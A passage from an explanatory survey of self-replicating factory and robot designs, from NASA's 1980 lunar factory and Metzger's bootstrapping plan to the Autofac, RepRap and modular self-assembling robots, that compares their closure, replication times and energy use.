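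The chart also compares replication times calculated in different ways. The NASA factory's one year excludes help from the new machines, while the probe's 53.7 years includes it. At its starting rate of 1.33% of its mass a year, the probe's seed would take 75 years to make its own mass, about five times the value on the line.

The two-phase plan shows why growth matters. Freitas calculated that the seed would have needed 390,000 years to build the probe if it had started immediately with only the machines it had brought. If the seed instead grew for 1,000 years before starting on probes, the factory would weigh 270 million tons and could build three probes every two years.

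As with the NASA factory, the time was an input. Freitas set both phases at 500 years and solved for the factory mass needed to finish one probe in the second phase. The equations give the same mass for any phase length. With 250-year phases, the seed would double every 26 years, and each ton of machinery would have to work twice as fast.

Freitas then checked whether machines that could work at the required speed would fit within the factory's mass of 346,000 tons. The identified subsystems came to 283,000 tons, leaving 18% of the total in reserve. But he assumed that ore refineries would process ten times as much per ton of plant as the 1970s design he started from, which reduced their mass to 59,100 tons. Without that assumption they would weigh 591,000 tons, more than the whole factory, and neither phase could keep to its schedule.

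Ore probably explains most of the gap between the probe and the lunar factory. Freitas's extraction ratio for the probe's factory is about 600 times the lunar factory's, partly because he assumed a separate batch of rock for each element. He suggested that materials better matched to the local rock could cut the probe's mass or replication time by a factor of ten or more.

### Are large replicators a bad investment?

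Freitas and Merkle use the chart to answer the common question of why nobody has self-replicating machines if replication is so easy. They argue that large replicators are too slow to be profitable. By their estimate, a modern industrial park or machine shop needs from a few months to a year to produce its own equivalent. Expanding it a millionfold takes 20 doublings, since 2²⁰ is about a million, or about 2 to 20 years. Venture capitalists want their money back in three to five years, but an investor in such a project would have to pay skilled people to operate the machines remotely throughout the expansion, with nothing to sell, and the finished factory might already be obsolete.

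According to the book, replicators built with nanotechnology would escape the problem because they could copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds. The book gives the time for a millionfold expansion as 200,000 seconds, or about two and a half days. That expansion needs only twenty doublings, which would take 20,000 seconds, or under six hours, so the error understates how quickly these replicators could multiply.

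Slow replication does not convincingly explain why no self-replicating factories exist. It might deter an investor from paying for 20 doublings, but a university or space agency could have built one factory and shown it making one copy, and none has done so.

The investment can still be a good one despite the delay. Suppose a factory doubles every year for 20 years, and the investor demands a return of 30% a year. Discounting at that rate divides the final value by 190, but the factory has grown a millionfold, so the investment's present value is still more than 5,000 times its cost. This assumes that running costs are small and that the machines keep their value. The probe's seed, growing at 1.3% a year, would not be commercially viable.

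The argument therefore depends on running costs, including operators' wages. If one person can run ten machines, a shop that grows from ten machines to ten million needs a million operators. A machine that makes its own value in new machinery each year returns 100% before costs. If the required return is 30%, the investment fails when wages, materials and energy take more than 70% of that value, which they easily could in a shop that depends on skilled people. The argument is much weaker against a factory that runs without people, like the one the NASA team designed.

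The other two objections are weaker. Venture capital has a horizon of three to five years, but governments and utilities routinely finance longer projects. If a factory doubles every year, most of its machines will be recent even after 20 years. Its design could still become obsolete unless the owners updated it as the factory grew.

The comparison with microscopic replicators depends on technology that nobody has built. On the book's line relating replication time to mass, a replicator that copies itself in 1,000 seconds would have about a hundredth of the mass of a bacterium. The most detailed design in the book is Freitas and Merkle's own molecular assembler, which would float in a liquid-filled chamber of 2 cubic micrometres and build copies of itself from acetylene. They estimate that it would have to be at least a thousand times faster to match living things. The line gives about an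 hour for a replicator of roughly that size, so the assembler would need about six weeks per copy.

At six weeks a copy, 20 doublings take more than two years, which is in the range Freitas and Merkle consider commercially hopeless for large machines. Microscopic replicators also need more doublings. Growing from the mass of a bacterium to one ton takes 60, or about seven years for the assembler. At 1,000 seconds a copy, 60 doublings would take 17 hours, so Freitas and Merkle's case depends on reaching that speed.

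The book also describes a large, fast replicator. Freitas and Merkle calculate that a convergent-assembly factory of 16 cubic metres could make a cubic metre of product every 100 seconds, and so reproduce its own volume in about 1,600 seconds. It would have 30 stages, each doubling the size of the parts, from a nanometre to a metre. A machine of that size would need several years by the quarter-power line. The factory is fast because they assume that its smallest machines can each handle a nanometre-sized block in 100 nanoseconds, so the overall size of a replicator matters much less than the size and speed of its smallest working parts. The calculated replication time is proportional to this handling time, so if each block took a tenth of a millisecond, the same factory would need nearly three weeks.

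## What did later closure analyses find?

The NASA team set out to design a seed that would work without people and make every part of its own copy. Most engineers who took up the problem after 1980 dropped one of those requirements, and the easiest change was to import the electronics instead of making them. Nearly all the short replication times since calculated from machine speeds are for designs that import electronics, finished metal or both.

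### Building from common materials

Klaus Lackner, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Wendt, a particle physicist at the University of Wisconsin, did try to design a system that would make everything on site. Their 1995 design used robots called *auxons*, from the Greek word for "grow", that would spread across a desert on Earth. Freitas and Merkle describe them as 10–30 centimetres in size, about one to every 10 square metres, running on a grid of electrified ceramic track. Some would scrape up dirt and carry it to ovens, while others would shape the metal into parts and solar panels or assemble the parts. The colony would double every three to six months.

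Bass interviewed both men for *Robot, Build Thyself*, which gives the seed's area as the size of a football field and the development cost as $1 billion to $100 billion. The system has no central computer. Each robot reacts to its immediate surroundings, and people occasionally reprogram some of them.

Lackner and Wendt's main contribution is the chemistry. Ordinary dirt holds most metals as oxides, and industry normally strips the oxygen from aluminium with the help of a fluorine compound, which is scarce in dirt. Their process uses only substances that it can recover:

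1. Hot silicon takes the oxygen from the oxides of iron, sodium, potassium and magnesium, which leaves the metals and quartz.
2. Carbon takes the oxygen from the quartz, which gives the silicon back and produces carbon monoxide.
3. Hydrogen reacts with the carbon monoxide to give the carbon back, plus water.
4. Electricity splits the water, which returns the hydrogen and releases the oxygen.

Carbon also extracts the aluminium. After an initial supply of silicon and carbon, the loop takes in only dirt and power. However, the furnaces run at up to 2,300°C, and Freitas and Merkle point out that hydrogen leaks easily at such temperatures and could explode in the Earth's atmosphere. Other designers have preferred acid processes like the LMF's, which run cooler.

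Bass reports that Lackner and Wendt had outlined a system with closure. Freitas and Merkle are stricter. They consider the chemistry closed, because all the process chemicals consist of the ten most common elements in desert topsoil, but point out that Lackner and Wendt did not list what the auxons, furnaces, heat sensors or chip plant are made of. Copper is not among the ten elements, so motors would probably need aluminium windings. Boron, which chipmakers add to silicon, is also missing, and it is unclear how the colony would make its chips.

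Because it uses only common elements, the factory has to process little more soil than it turns into machinery, whereas the NASA team's US mix of elements required nearly 3,000 tons of soil per ton of factory.

The three-month doubling time looks tight on energy grounds. According to Bass, a colony of a million square kilometres would produce 25 times the world's electricity output of the time. That is roughly 37 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, or about 290 megajoules per square metre in three months. Conventional smelting takes about 50 megajoules of electricity per kilogram of aluminium, so even if all of that energy went to smelting, each square metre could produce less than 6 kg. Its share of a 20 kg auxon already takes 2 kg, and the panels, track and furnaces have to come out of the rest. Doubling in six months instead would double the available energy.

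Bass's growth figures are also inconsistent. An area the size of a football field that doubles every six months would reach about 5,600 square kilometres in ten years, not the whole of North America. Covering the continent would take 32 doublings, or sixteen years at that rate and eight years at the faster rate of one doubling every three months.

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, has worked on shortening the list of things a factory must be able to make. In *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016), he called the need for near-100% closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue. His approach starts from the observation that rovers, robot arms and 3D printers are all arrangements of electric motors and electronic controllers, so a machine that can make both from local materials can make most of the rest. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering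 Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) therefore treats printing a motor from basic materials as the key step towards a lunar replicator.

In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (2017), Ellery gives lunar substitutes for the usual engineering materials and parts. Iron and steel replace aluminium and titanium in structures. Electromagnets with silicon-steel cores replace the rare-earth magnets in motors, nickel or fernico (an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt) replaces copper wire, and vacuum tubes replace chips.

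As with the LMF's catalysts, the substitutes work less well. Nickel has about four times the electrical resistance of copper and fernico nearly thirty times, so motors wound with them waste more power as heat. Tubes have a bigger drawback, which is their weight. If each of the 500 megabits that the NASA team allowed for a digging robot's software needed one tube weighing a gram, the memory would weigh five times as much as the whole seed. Ellery avoids much of this by using simple neural circuits, whose behaviour depends on fixed connections instead of a stored program. The circuit he reported in 2017 had two neurons and steered a desktop rover around obstacles. Controlling a robot that can assemble a furnace would be far harder, and his group had not yet printed any electronics.

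Some of Ellery's substitutes are also scarce in lunar soil. He expects to get nickel and iron from metal asteroids buried under parts of the Moon's surface. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) argues that closure favours a few common materials and simple designs, and that asteroid material makes full physical closure possible. His factory needs fewer kinds of part than the LMF but a more specific site, since the LMF was to run on ordinary soil from the plains.

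He assumes that a generation takes six months and concludes that one machine would lead to about a million within six years. Six years is twelve generations, which would produce 4,096 machines if each made one copy per generation. To get near a million, each must make two copies per generation, which triples the population every six months and gives 531,441. The claim therefore requires each machine to copy itself every three months.

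### Landing a workshop and growing the factory

Gregory Chirikjian of Johns Hopkins University asked whether the first landing had to include a factory. NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts funded his six-month study, which he finished in March 2004. His design for a complete lunar factory covers about a square kilometre and has robots, a refinery, a parts plant, a solar power system and electromagnetic guns that could launch material into orbit or send copies of the factory to distant parts of the Moon.

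The first shipment would weigh only 5–10 tons and consist of two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels. Operators on Earth would use it to build the rest by remote control. Freitas and Merkle explain that the refinery supplies material for castings, which become parts for new copies of every subsystem. The robots' controllers would use relays and vacuum tubes because these can be made from lunar materials.

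Chirikjian proposed a system that needed "no other inputs" than lunar resources. By the final report he had changed this to "little input", and he put the factory ten to forty years away. Freitas and Merkle report no replication time or closure percentage for it. The study supports the idea that a small landing could start the process, but it does not estimate how long growth into a factory would take.

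Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues did estimate it in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), a plan they first published in 2013, when Metzger was at NASA's Kennedy Space Center. Their first set of equipment cannot copy itself, and they do not call it a replicator. It builds cruder machines, which build slightly better ones, until the industry can make everything. They compare this to taking the Moon through the technology of the 1700s, 1800s and 1900s in a few decades, with the knowledge already available and Earth supplying the difficult parts.

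The first set weighs 7.7 tons and contains five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three human-shaped robots and a 2-ton power station. The plan compares the mass of each later machine with that of its first-generation equivalent, because parts made from poor alloys have to be thicker to be strong enough.

| Generation | Relative mass | Electronics | Target share of electronics made on the Moon | Control |
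|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | arrive inside finished machines | none | remote, or by people on site |
| 2.0 | 2.5 | imported in complete boxes | none | remote |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | crude parts such as resistors made locally, boxes imported | not set | remote |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | circuit boards made locally, chips imported | 90% | remote, with trials of autonomy |
| 4.0 | 1 | chip-making machines under construction | 95% | closely supervised autonomy |
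| 5.0 | 1 | chips made locally | 99% | loosely supervised autonomy |
| 6.0 | 1 | everything made locally | 100% | nearly full autonomy |

The target shares count only electronics. By mass, closure is high almost from the start. Apart from robots and the power station, the machines in one second-generation set weigh about 12.2 tons. If their electronics weigh as much as in the first set, the imports are about 345 kg of electronics and 450 kg of robots, so the set is about 94% closed by mass even though it makes none of its electronics. At the third generation, making 90% of the electronics locally corresponds to more than 99% closure by mass, not counting the motors and cameras that the robots still need from Earth.

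To get from there to 100%, the third generation has to build 80 tons of construction equipment, ten times the mass of the first landing, so that the fourth can build dust-free laboratories for making chips. Metzger and colleagues accept this so that imports don't grow with the industry. Friedman's objection doesn't apply to their chip plant because they build it on the Moon, once there are many machines to supply.

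### How fast could the workshop grow?

The pace depends mainly on the printers. Eight printers, each making half a kilogram an hour and running 70% of the time, produce 24.5 tons of parts a year. At that rate, one second-generation set would take about six months to print, well within the two years the plan allows for each generation.

Commercial printers of the period managed only 0.10–0.15 kg an hour in metal or plastic. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, recalculated the first equipment set's output as 24.5 tons a year at 0.5 kg an hour and 4.9 tons at 0.1. At the lower speed, one second-generation set takes two and a half years. Metzger and colleagues warned that a generation could last as long as ten years, during which machines would break down and the wages of operators on Earth would add up.

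Adding printers speeds up replication only to a point, because the factory has to print the printers too. With a very large number of them, the replication time approaches the time a printer takes to make its own mass. Metzger and colleagues put this at about three months for a 300 kg printer making 0.1 kg an hour for 70% of the time, or 7.5 months if the copy is 2.5 times as heavy. These inputs actually give nearly six months and nearly fifteen months. Three months is about right for their smaller printer, which weighs 169 kg without its electronics. Their better alternative to adding printers is to print moulds and cast the parts, which they expected to reach 1 kg an hour.

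The plan's best-known figures, 12 tons landed and about 20 years, come from its slow case, in which the machines work at half their maximum rate so that the industry stays small until it can make its own chips. This case ends with 156 tons of equipment, 13 times the landed mass, and 60 robots. The fast case ends with as much as 40,000 tons of equipment, about a thousand times the landed mass, and 100,000 robots, but it requires landing 41 tons, more than three times as much as the slow case.

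The 20-year figure is also hard to match to the schedule. Six generations two years apart take ten to twelve years, depending on whether the half-step at 2.5 counts separately. Metzger and colleagues estimate that the slow case delays the benefits by about eight years, which may account for the difference. In *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, Metzger (2016) later allowed "several decades" for establishing the industry.

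Other assumptions matter as much as the printers:

- Sunlight for 40% of the month instead of 70% cuts growth more than tenfold. The higher figure requires a site near the poles, on a peak that is almost always lit.
- Robots that take three times as long to assemble each machine raise the landed mass to about 83 tons, because more robots have to come from Earth. Stretching the plan by six to eight years avoids this.
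- Development and the operators' wages are outside the estimate altogether. The team compared launch costs only, and found that landing 12 tons instead of 100 would cut the cost of reaching low Earth orbit from $4 billion to about $0.5 billion at the prices of the time.

In the slow case, the mass of equipment levels off near 100 tons before growing rapidly. Metzger and colleagues thought this might be significant because it matches the mass of the NASA seed. The match is weak confirmation, because 100 tons was only the NASA team's trial value.

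Metzger and colleagues retire nearly all equipment at the end of its generation, a cautious choice that the 1980 growth formulas lack. Turyshev, a physicist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, works out what wear does to a settlement's stock of machinery. If *K* is the stock, *P* the new machinery arriving each year and δ the fraction that wears out for good each year, then

dK/dt = P − δK.

The stock stops growing when wear equals supply, at K = P/δ. In his example, a supply of 3,000 tons a year would reach the target in 9 years without wear and about 13 with it, which implies that roughly 6% of the stock wears out each year. At 1,000 tons a year, the stock levels off below the target. Wear of 6% a year only slightly slows a factory that doubles every year, but it cancels more than half the growth of one that takes ten years to make its own mass.

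Turyshev also calculated that a local plant designed to make 100 tons of products a year cuts deliveries over ten years from 1,000 tons to 419. The plant takes three years to reach full output. The 419 tons consist of machinery, inputs the plant cannot make, and supplies for the early years. They are 42% of the original deliveries, far more than the 5–10% expected from closure figures, because ten years is a short time for the plant to make up for the mass delivered to set it up.

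### Importing the hard parts

Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein instead limited their design to technology that engineers could build soon. Their paper *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) describes a spacecraft of under 100 kg that would mine asteroids, print metal parts and assemble them with its robot arm. They judged that it could fly within ten years, with operators on Earth handling some of the navigation. The first probe's chips, sensors, radios and solar cells would all come from Earth.

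Borgue and Hein's breakdown has 47 kg that the probe replicates and 23 kg that it does not. They call the replicated share roughly 70%, though it comes to 67%. Even 67% is too high, because it counts the whole printer and the whole mining system, 45 kg together, as replicated. Elsewhere they list the wiring of both systems and the electrical parts of their motors as items to bring from Earth.

The advantage over ordinary probes is small at this level. A conventional probe without mining or printing equipment weighs 25 kg, so each copy saves only 2 kg of launch mass, while the first self-replicating probe weighs 45 kg more than a conventional one. With these masses, it takes 23 copies to break even. Borgue and Hein give about 17, which fits a replicated share slightly above 67%. They find that break-even takes seven copies if the share rises to 75%, and four at 90%. The "under 100 kg" figure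 excludes the parts for 17 copies, which would add nearly 400 kg to the first launch.

They gave no replication time and acknowledged that they had sacrificed detail on the replication process. The probe stops copying when its stock of parts runs out, so the replication time would affect when the last copy appears but not how many copies are made.

An asteroid-mining plan, *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023), uses the same method on a larger scale. One probe carries enough vitamins for 3,000 robots called spiders, which build 95–99% of themselves and their helpers from the asteroid, using mechanical methods from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The plan claims 100% closure until the vitamins run out, but any machine could meet that standard by carrying enough spare parts.

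The smallest and fastest of these designs is the Autofac, a machine shop for use on Earth that an engineer proposed online in 2024. It weighs 50 kg and contains robot arms and miniature machine tools in a metal shed one metre on each side. Its owner would supply about 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and it would build a second Autofac next to itself in about a month.

The replication time comes from a chain of estimates:

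1. A machinist would need about a year to build the contents of a full-size machine shop. This figure takes the price of the machines, subtracts the cost of the steel and treats the remainder as wages. A professional machinist agreed with it.
2. The Autofac is a fifth of the size. If its tools move at the same speed, each operation has a fifth as far to go, so the work takes a fifth as long.
3. It runs day and night, which saves another factor of four.
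4. Its robot arms are clumsier than a person, which doubles the time.

The result is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The scaling step also underlies Freitas and Merkle's cube-root law. The five weeks is calculated, unlike the NASA team's one year, and the weakest input is the assumption that the machine can do a machinist's work at half a machinist's speed.

By weight, the Autofac's inputs are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including the electronics. That last 2% is about a kilogram per machine and must be supplied for every copy. The inventor imagined a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, three years after the first, with their own steel mills and windmills. They would need a million tons of mostly high-grade components. At 3 kilowatts each, they would also draw 3 terawatts, close to the world's average electricity use.

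Readers who knew manufacturing raised several objections, and he answered some of them well:

- *Cutting tools wear out, and modern ones use carbide.* He replied that a shop can cut, harden and resharpen tools of high-speed steel, as shops did before carbide. A critic pointed out that high-speed steel contains uncommon metals.
- *Each copy would be less precise than its parent.* Toolmakers solved this between about 1750 and 1840, with methods for making accurate tools on less accurate ones. A little of that work in every generation would hold the precision constant.
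- *It can't make chips, circuit boards, lenses or camera sensors.* This is true, and one critic thought that the imported kit would take far more of the effort than its weight suggests.
- *The specialists who chose plastics and carbide did so because they were cheaper.* On this view a simplified shop must lose to the ordinary economy. His answer was that the aim is short replication time, and the shop has only to produce more value than it consumes.

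A more serious doubt concerned the software. One reader had worked at a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its cells often ran unattended for six hours or more, but people still had to fix problems. The inventor planned to let the Autofac ask people for help, but the help each machine needed would have to fall as fast as the number of machines grew. Another reader thought that a version with imported electronics and remote operators had been technically possible for decades but would not be profitable. That is probably the fairest assessment of the hardware, but the five weeks would still depend on the control software.

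### Can one compare the figures?

In the table below, a dash means no figure. The NASA design is there for reference.

| Design | Seed | Time | Closure, and what it counts | Imports | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA team's LMF | 100 tons | replicates in 1 working year (2 calendar years), assumed | 100% by chemical element; no figure for parts | none if fully closed | autonomous |
| Auxons | a football field of machinery | doubles in 3–6 months | process chemicals only | none intended | autonomous, occasional reprogramming |
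| Chirikjian's lunar factory | 5–10 tons | 10–40 years to develop | — | "little" | remote, then autonomous |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tons, then 12 or 41 tons in all | about 6 months to print a second-generation set; about 20 years to full closure | 90% rising to 100% of electronics; about 94% by mass at generation 2 | robots and electronics, later only chips | remote, then autonomous |
| Ellery | — | 6 months a generation, assumed | near 100% of matter, energy and information, as a goal | none intended | neural circuits |
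| Borgue and Hein | 70 kg, plus 23 kg of parts per copy | — | about 70% by mass | chips, sensors, solar cells, wiring | partly from Earth |
| Asteroid spiders | one probe | — | 95–99% local material | vitamins for 3,000 robots | autonomous |
| Autofac | 50 kg | replicates in 5 weeks | about 98% by mass, counting bought steel | steel, lubricant, electronics | software in a data centre, with human help |

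The figures in the closure column can't be ranked against one another because they depend on what is counted. The Autofac's figure is 98% and that of Borgue and Hein's probe is 70%, but the probe mines its own metal from an asteroid, while the Autofac uses purchased steel. The Autofac therefore has high production closure but no material closure, since it collects none of its own raw material. Metzger and colleagues' second generation would have 94% closure by machine mass but none for electronics alone.

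Turyshev keeps a separate account for each class of equipment rather than calculating a single closure percentage. He requires each account to stay in surplus, because extra structural metal cannot replace a missing sensor or catalyst.

The replication times show a clearer pattern, in which designs that import some parts generally replicate faster than those that make everything. The Autofac, with bought steel and electronics, takes five weeks. O'Neill's partly self-replicating factories were to double in 90 days, and a workshop that imports its electronics and robots could print its successor in about six months. The LMF, which imports nothing, would take two calendar years. Auxons and Ellery's machines seem to be exceptions, since both are supposed to make all their own parts and still replicate within six months. But Ellery assumed his figure, and Lackner and Wendt did not specify all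 the equipment that the auxons would have to copy.

Nobody has measured the rate in a working system either. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models the growth of humanoid robots and separates two sources of growth: factories that people run, which it fits to projections for 2025–2050, and robots that help build more robots. It describes the strength of the second effect as "presently unmeasured". The paper uses "closure" in a different, mathematical sense, to mean an assumption that completes a set of equations.

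Energy use per kilogram of machinery is a rough cross-check that does not depend on how closure is counted. The LMF would use a nominal 1.7 megawatts to make 100 tons of machinery in a working year, or about 530 megajoules per kilogram. The Autofac would use about 180 megajoules per kilogram, but only for cutting and assembling bought metal. In Turyshev's 1,000-person settlement, making equipment locally raises average power from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts, or about 135 megajoules per kilogram. Metzger and colleagues' first set draws 64 kilowatts to make 4 kg of parts an hour, or 58 megajoules per kilogram, although concentrated sunlight supplies some of the heat.

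If their workshop needed as much energy per kilogram as the LMF, it would draw nearly 600 kilowatts, and a larger share of its output would have to go into solar cells. In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) counts a factory as doubled only when both its mass and its electric power have doubled. He expects about 50 doublings to produce 10¹⁹ tons of structures and machinery, which implies a starting mass of roughly 9,000 tons, 90 times that of the NASA seed.

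## How much of themselves have real machines made?

Nobody has built any of the designs in that table. Existing machines copy themselves only from inputs that are already heavily processed, such as motorised modules or plastic filament. Machines that start from rawer inputs need more help from people.

### Robots that assemble robots

The clearest success, and one of the oldest, is a LEGO robot that Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian built at Johns Hopkins University. In *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system* (2003), they said they believed it was the first fully autonomous robot to copy itself.

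Each copy consists of four modules: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. The experimenters lay these out at known places on a 2-by-3-metre floor marked with painted lines. The robot follows a line until a light sensor detects a module, grips it, and follows another line to a silver spot where the new controller sits. It pushes the module into place, and magnets and shaped blocks align it with the controller. After three such trips the copy is complete. Twenty seconds later it switches itself on and drives to the starting point, ready to build another copy.

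The robot's replication cycle takes 135 seconds. Freitas and Merkle quote Suthakorn's account of more than 20 trials, a few of which had slight gripping errors because someone had placed a module badly. All the copies could also make copies, so the robot passed the NASA team's Fertility Test.

The LEGO robot's replication time of 135 seconds is shorter than the 1,000 seconds that Freitas and Merkle hoped for from nanotechnology, but only because the robot makes none of its own parts. At 45 seconds a module, two such robots could place a million parts in about nine months, which is faster than the LMF requires. But the LEGO robot handles a few kinds of module, each in a known place and shaped to fit its neighbour, while the LMF's robots would have to handle about a thousand kinds of loose part.

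Suthakorn and Chirikjian accepted that a truly self-replicating robot would have to assemble all its own subsystems from the most fundamental components. Their students tried this for the controller, with LEGO arms meant to copy their own control circuits out of transistors, resistors and capacitors. The arms were to do this by self-inspection, examining their own structure instead of reading a stored description, which is what von Neumann's machine would read.

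Simpler parts make assembly harder. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes a positioning machine that an engineer named Moses built in 2002 from 16 kinds of snap-together part. It could assemble a copy if it had enough parts, but its structure was too flexible and it needed outside help. In *Robotic Self-Replication* (Lee and Chirikjian, 2007), a robot assembled six subsystems, which were simpler than the LEGO robot's four, in a partly prepared space.

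Hod Lipson's group at Cornell built robots from one kind of module, a cube with electromagnets on its faces. Each cube is split diagonally into two halves that swivel against each other. A stack of cubes can bend like an arm and pick up more cubes. According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, a tower of four copied itself in two and a half minutes. The experimenters put new cubes at feeding stations, plates in the floor supplied the power, and the unfinished copy helped build itself.

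A group at MIT builds both robots and structures from matching lattice blocks. In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues (2022) calculated how much faster construction would be if robots could copy themselves. When one robot carries one block at a time, the time to build a cube grows with the fourth power of the cube's width, because a wider cube needs more blocks and longer trips. If the robot first builds one helper for each block of width, the time grows only with the third power. For a cube 64 blocks wide, this makes construction roughly 64 times faster. The trips still get longer, as they would in a growing LMF, so in their plan robots also build bigger robots that carry bigger loads.

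Magnets held the system's modules together, and Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld (2024), in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, later wrote that these joints were too weak for the system to reproduce itself. They replaced the magnetic joints with solder that melts when a heater switches on. Their robot has eight modules (two grippers, two wrists and four elbows) and builds a second robot by stacking one module at a time. Each joint takes about six minutes to melt and cool, so the seven joints of a copy need at least 42 minutes. When the stack gets too tall for the first robot to reach, the half-built robot moves itself to bring the next joint within range. The two robots then built a small beam strong enough to hold one of them.

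The most recent example is *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Lipson's current group at Columbia. Its robots are built from identical modules, each with two motors, a battery and a microcontroller. An operator drives a robot of three or five modules towards spare modules scattered on the floor, which attach to it by magnets. Once the parent has collected enough, the new modules fold up into a body like its own and the two robots twist apart.

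| Robot | Modules per copy | Time per copy | What people supplied or did | Has a copy made a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suthakorn and colleagues' LEGO robot | 4 | 135 seconds | modules in fixed places, painted lines | yes |
| Lipson's cubes | 4 | 2.5 minutes | cubes at feeding stations, power through the floor | — |
| Smith and colleagues' lattice robot | 8 | at least 42 minutes | each module by hand, commands from a central computer | no, but it helped to build a beam |
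| Zhang and colleagues' robots | 3 or 5 | — | scattered modules, steering by an operator | not tested |

In 2003, the LEGO robot ran unattended and produced copies that could copy themselves. The two newest robots do not match this, though they work under harder conditions in other respects. Smith and colleagues' joints have to support a robot's weight, and Zhang and colleagues' spare modules need no fixed positions. But Zhang and colleagues report only one success for each body shape, and their operator judged by eye whether a module had docked.

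Modular robots may be useful for repair before replication. The Engineer suggested that robots on Mars could carry spare modules to rebuild themselves. *Robot Metabolism* (2024) describes a step in that direction. Its bar-shaped modules form larger robots by picking up loose bars, and these robots can replace a dead bar. An operator controlled the bars in every physical experiment.

### RepRap, a printer that prints some of its own parts

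RepRap starts from a rawer material, plastic filament. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, invented this 3D printer to make parts for copies of itself, which people would assemble. He reasoned that people are dexterous and machines are accurate, and that owners would do the work because the printer could also make things they wanted. He compared this to clover's reliance on bumblebees for pollination, an example from Samuel Butler.

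For the sake of closure, Bowyer's team ruled out every kind of 3D printing that uses a laser, because the printer was unlikely to be able to make one. The LMF, by contrast, depended on a laser.

A commercial 3D printer made the plastic parts for the first RepRap. In 2008 that RepRap printed the plastic parts for a second machine, which people assembled. On 29 May the second machine made its first part, a belt tensioner, in about 20 minutes. Jones and colleagues conclude that copies need not get worse with each generation, because owners can adjust each new machine until it is as accurate as its parent. Their evidence is one small part, and the adjustment requires callipers, which the printer cannot make.

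The best-known figure for how much of itself RepRap makes is 48%, from *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009). Sells counted the parts of the second machine, leaving out the nuts, bolts and washers. Other ways of counting give very different shares. The percentages by mass in this table are calculated from the volume of the printed parts, at 1.25 grams per millilitre of plastic, and the weight of each machine.

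| What is counted | Share printed |
|---|---|
| Parts, without fasteners | 48% |
| Parts, without fasteners, in a later version with plain bearings | 57% |
| All parts | 13% |
| Mass, first version (14 kg) | about 11% |
| Mass, second version (7 kg) | about 20% |

The printed share by count was the same in both versions, but the share by mass nearly doubled because the second version was much lighter. Jones and colleagues point out that an owner could glue the machine together instead of bolting it. That would raise the printed share of all parts from 13% to around 48%, although the printer would make hardly any additional parts.

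Closure by mass is high in the lunar designs because the imports are light, but low in RepRap because the imports include steel rods and motors. RepRap owners also buy the electronics, belts, bearings, heated nozzle and power supply, mostly from ordinary shops. They buy the filament too, so material closure is zero. Jones and colleagues hoped that people could grow starch and turn it into plastic at home, and reported managing the hardest step, drying the lactic acid.

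Sells thought the 48% could rise to 67% in the near future, and to 94% with new tool heads for resin, conductive metal and flexible plastic. Motors, cable and some of the electronics would still come from outside. The RepRap project later claimed 70%. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* calls RepRap about a quarter of a self-replicating machine, because it makes half its parts and making parts is half the job. Counting the bolts would lower that estimate.

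Replication time depends on whether people's work is included. The printer lays down 15 millilitres of plastic an hour, so the 1,110 millilitres in the second version take about three days to print. Printing its own weight in plastic would take about sixteen days. RepRap's *Doubling time*, a page of rough guesses by the project's volunteers, estimates 36 hours for the printing and a week for a full generation, including assembly and adjustment by people. If the number of printers doubled every week, starting from one, there would be more than one for every person on Earth after 33 weeks.

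The real population grew much more slowly. Jones and colleagues counted four machines at the start of 2008 and estimated 4,500 two and a half years later, which is one doubling every three months. That rate overstates replication, since the total includes printers that companies and hobbyists made by other means, and nobody knows how many came from another RepRap. *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), a Hackaday opinion piece, put the share of owners who print other printers at "an infinitesimal percentage". A mass-produced printer cost much less than printing one and buying the remaining parts, so printing speed did not limit growth. RepRap had to compete with ordinary factories, but a lunar factory would not.

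### Car plants and robot plants

Ford's River Rouge complex started from the rawest inputs of any case here. Freitas and Merkle describe a 1,100-acre site, with 100 miles of internal railway, that made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines. They write that the rubber came from Ford's plantations in Brazil, but Ford only started those in the late 1920s and they never produced much, so the plant must have relied on bought rubber.

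River Rouge shows that one site can turn ore into a machine as complicated as a car. It did not build a copy of itself, though, and it needed a very large human workforce and nearly 400 times the area of the LMF's first platform.

Factories where robots build robots come closer in what they produce. The best-known belong to FANUC, a Japanese company that uses its own robots to machine and assemble new ones in plants near Mount Fuji. Journalists usually repeat the claim that these plants make about 50 robots a day and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. FANUC also makes motors, controllers and small machining centres, so its products include many of the machines such a factory uses. But it buys materials, chips, bearings and at least some of its precision gears from other companies, and people design, maintain and supply the plants.

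The output figure covers only robots, so it is not the plant's replication time. A plant with 1,000 robots that made 50 a day would match its own robot population in 20 days, but it would not have made its building, conveyors, power supply or bought parts. Those would probably be most of the work of copying the plant.

### Which of the NASA team's phases has anyone reached?

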